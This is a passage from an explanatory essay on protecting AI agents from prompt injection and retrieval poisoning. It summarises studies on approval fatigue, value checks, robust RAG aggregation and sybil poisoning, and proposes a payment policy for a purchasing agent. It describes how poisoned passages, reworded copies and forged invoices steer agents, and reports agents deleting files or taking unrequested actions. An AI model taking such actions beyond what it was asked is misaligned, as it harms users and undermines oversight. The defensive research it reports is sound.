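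Anthropic published these figures to justify making the classifier the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a clerk who might send $50,000 to a thief. Both facts are reasons to doubt the exact rate, but neither explains why the testers did worse as the prompts accumulated.

Users might therefore consider each prompt more carefully if they saw fewer of them. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. This is encouraging for endorsement, where users also answer one larger question, although many users probably rejected a plan because they wanted the work done differently.

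An experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) suggests the opposite. Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what they had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. Another group first set standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The group with rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67 per cent of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent in the first group.

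They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules, they had personally approved 133. Yan assigned some late recruits directly to the rules group, so the comparison isn't fully randomized, and the study had no attacker. Still, the result suggests that people won't necessarily make good decisions just because they see fewer prompts.

An approval prompt should also show what the action would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In another 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A payment prompt should show the account number in the contract next to the one the agent is about to use, and the harness, not the model, should fetch both.

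A company also should not infer trust from a long run of approvals. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when short of time. With an "always allow" button, an approval given this way becomes a permanent rule.

### Endorsing a value without asking anyone

Software can endorse some values more reliably than a tired person can. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) apply a principle called robust endorsement, under which a value must not be able to influence the check on it. Their system, SA-CUA, controls a computer through its screen. A component that hasn't seen the value works out what to expect, using only trusted sources. Ordinary software then compares the value with that expectation.

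For example, if a user wants to send a report to a colleague, SA-CUA looks up the colleague's address in the user's contact book and compares it with the address in the email, so a lookalike address fails the check. An attacker can cause a genuine task to fail but can't get their own address accepted. Asking a second model whether the address looks right would be weaker, because the text it reviews could contain an argument for accepting the address.

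Seip and colleagues tested 78 tasks in which the attacker replaced a correct value with a false one of the same type, such as one email address with another. With GPT-5.6-Luna as the model, these attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent in 38.5 per cent of cases and never against SA-CUA. SA-CUA also completed more of the tasks, 69.2 per cent compared with 60.3. But it completed fewer than the ordinary agent on two collections of tasks without attacks, 38.9 per cent compared with 58.3 on one and 49.5 per cent compared with 91.9 on the other.

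Part of this loss comes from tasks that depend on information no trusted source can confirm. If a user asks for a laptop with a particular feature, the seller's description may be the only evidence that a laptop has it. Seip and colleagues also had to treat GitHub as a reference for some values, although anyone can publish there, because the tasks that needed those values would otherwise have been impossible.

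The purchasing agent can check an account number against the contract this way, but it can't check an invoice's amount as strictly because the contract doesn't show how much arrived.

### Combining answers from separate sources

Where no single source deserves full trust, an agent can look for agreement among several. Suppose three sources each have a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt, independently of one another, and the agent accepts whatever at least two of them support. With *p* = 0.05, the chance that a majority is corrupt is

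3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 0.007125 + 0.000125 = 0.00725

or 0.725 per cent, about a seventh of the risk of relying on one source. For a payment, the company could require all three to agree. The chance that all three are corrupt is only 0.0125 per cent, but an attacker who corrupts any one of them can then hold up the payment, and the chance that at least one is corrupt is about 14 per cent.

When a language model reads three documents together, a command planted in one can change how it reads the other two, so agreement between those two doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) addressed this with RobustRAG in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. RobustRAG divides the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and combines the answers, so one poisoned passage can corrupt only one group's answer.

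Combining the answers is hard because "Everest" and "the highest is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer and counts each keyword at most once per answer. It then gives the model only the frequent keywords, without the passages, and asks for a final answer. On one set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71 per cent correctly when there was no attack. For 38 per cent, Xiang and colleagues could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever the attacker wrote, provided the number of poisoned passages stayed within a fixed limit. They mainly studied one poisoned passage among ten.

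Newer methods are designed to lose less information. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also has the model answer from each document separately, but then uses a second model to find contradictions between the answers. It keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't conflict and gives them to the main model in full. If two sets are equally large, it keeps the one with higher-ranked documents, on the theory that an attacker will find it harder to reach the top of the search results. Its guarantee covers attacks on up to a fifth of the documents, provided that the second model rarely misses a contradiction. That model scored 91 per cent on ordinary tests of contradiction and 70 per cent on deliberately difficult ones.

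*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) forms every possible combination of a few passages, turns each combination into a vector, and chooses one near the centre of the tightest cluster that contains more than half of them. This avoids generating a separate answer for each document. With 20 per cent of the retrieved passages poisoned, the method cut the attack success rate to 1 per cent, and 71 per cent of answers were correct. It needs more than half of the combinations to be clean. Ten passages taken in pairs give 45 combinations. Two poisoned passages leave 28 clean combinations, which is enough, but three leave 21, which is fewer than half.

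All these methods therefore depend on a limit to how much the attacker can plant. Xiang and colleagues concede that if the poisoned passages outnumber the useful ones, even a person couldn't answer correctly from the passages alone. PoisonedRAG filled nearly all the search results with poisoned passages, well past that point.

### Sources that share an origin

The figure of 0.725 per cent holds only if the sources fail independently. If two of the three come from the same publisher, corrupting that publisher is enough to win the vote, and the risk returns to 5 per cent regardless of the third source. If the three sources are otherwise independent but run on the same server, and there is a 1 per cent chance that someone takes it over, the total risk is about 1.7 per cent, more than twice the original figure.

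Reworded copies are easy to miss. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, gave a model ten passages, six supporting a false answer and two supporting the true one. The model gave the false answer to 4.0 per cent of questions when the six were almost identical, and to 22.8 per cent when they made the same claim in different words. A filter that looked for shared words caught all the near-identical groups and none of the reworded ones. The near-identical copies still did harm, because with them the model answered only 16.4 per cent of questions correctly. For most of the rest, it declined to answer or gave some other wrong answer.

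Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that no method which sees only the reports can reliably distinguish copies from independent confirmation, because both can produce exactly the same text. Let Θ be the fact in question, *R* the reports already received and *Z* a new one. The new report adds nothing if

*I*(Θ; *Z* | *R*) = 0

which means that someone who knows *R* learns nothing more about Θ from *Z*. Bara had agents write reports on made-up documents and then combined the reports as if they were independent. With one report, the resulting 
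range of estimates contained the truth 94.0 per cent of the time. With 32 reports based on the same evidence, it did so only 26.3 per cent of the time, because the extra reports made the range narrower without making it more accurate.

A simple formula shows how little such reports can add. If *m* reports have errors with correlation ρ, they are worth about

*m* / (1 + ρ(*m* − 1))

independent reports. With a correlation of 0.7, 32 reports are worth about 1.4.

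Using several models doesn't help if they all read the same documents. In a test described in *TriShieldRAG* (2026), models from three companies had an agreement score of 0.96 while giving wrong answers 99 per cent of the time, because all the text they retrieved was poisoned. A reviewer may not help either. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that read the same feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, both when they voted and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their reports.

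A company therefore has to count origins instead of documents. Provenance records can show that two reports used the same source, and signatures can show that two pages have the same publisher, but neither can show that two differently named publishers belong to the same person.

### What an attestation should be allowed to raise

A supplier's valid signature on an invoice should raise the agent's trust that the invoice came from that supplier. The agent may then tell the clerk that the supplier is asking for $30,000, instead of only that somebody is.

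A signature should raise trust in a field only if the signer has authority over that field or knows the facts at first hand. The legal department decides which account the company pays, so its signature can justify trusting an account number. The supplier knows what it is charging, so its signature can establish what the invoice claims, but not whether the goods arrived. A second signed statement from the supplier wouldn't be independent evidence of delivery, because it would come from the same source.

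An attestation should almost never be enough to make a whole document trusted, because a valid signature can cover false passages, as in the signed-pack experiment. A reasonable exception is a short payment procedure that the finance director has read in full and signed.

### An admission policy for the purchasing agent

The company could write the following policy for its purchasing agent. It adds two sources, the warehouse's delivery record and the agent's own notes, to the original four.

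| Source | May inform | May trigger | Needs a second source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's request | Which supplier and order to deal with | A payment task | Any account number, against the contract |
| Contract | Price, account and payment terms | Nothing | A change of account, by phoning a number already on file |
| Signed invoice | What the supplier is charging, and for which order | A draft payment | The amount, against the contract and the delivery record |
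| Unsigned invoice or other email | That somebody has made a request | A question to the clerk | Everything it states |
| Delivery record | What arrived and what went back | A hold on payment | A quantity the warehouse didn't count itself |
| Company wiki | How to prepare a payment | Nothing | Any exception to the payment rules, from the finance director |
| Agent's notes | Where to look | A new search | Every figure, against the original document |
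| Payroll file | Nothing | Nothing | Not applicable, because the agent can't open it |

The harness enforces the policy and pays a signed invoice only to the account in the contract. It also checks that

amount ≤ price × quantity received − credits − earlier payments

For the order of chairs, the harness looks up the $20,000 credit note itself. The limit before any payment is $50 × 1,000 − $20,000 = $30,000, so the harness stops the genuine invoice for $50,000.

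An outsider's forged invoice has no valid signature, so the most the agent can do with it is ask the clerk. An email from the supplier's hijacked mailbox can't change the account, because somebody has to phone the supplier first. An attacker who edits the wiki to say that urgent invoices need no delivery check may confuse the agent, but the harness will still check for delivery. The clerk will spend more time on invoices from small suppliers that can't sign them, since a person has to confirm each one.

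The company should also require human approval for any payment above a set amount, perhaps $10,000. The clerk would see the account, the invoice amount and the calculated limit, all taken directly from the records. Approving that payment would not endorse the email or the invoice.

The policy depends on its sources being independent. If warehouse staff copy the quantity from the supplier's delivery note without counting the chairs, the delivery record repeats the supplier's claim. A dishonest supplier could then bill for 1,000 chairs, deliver 600, and pass every check.
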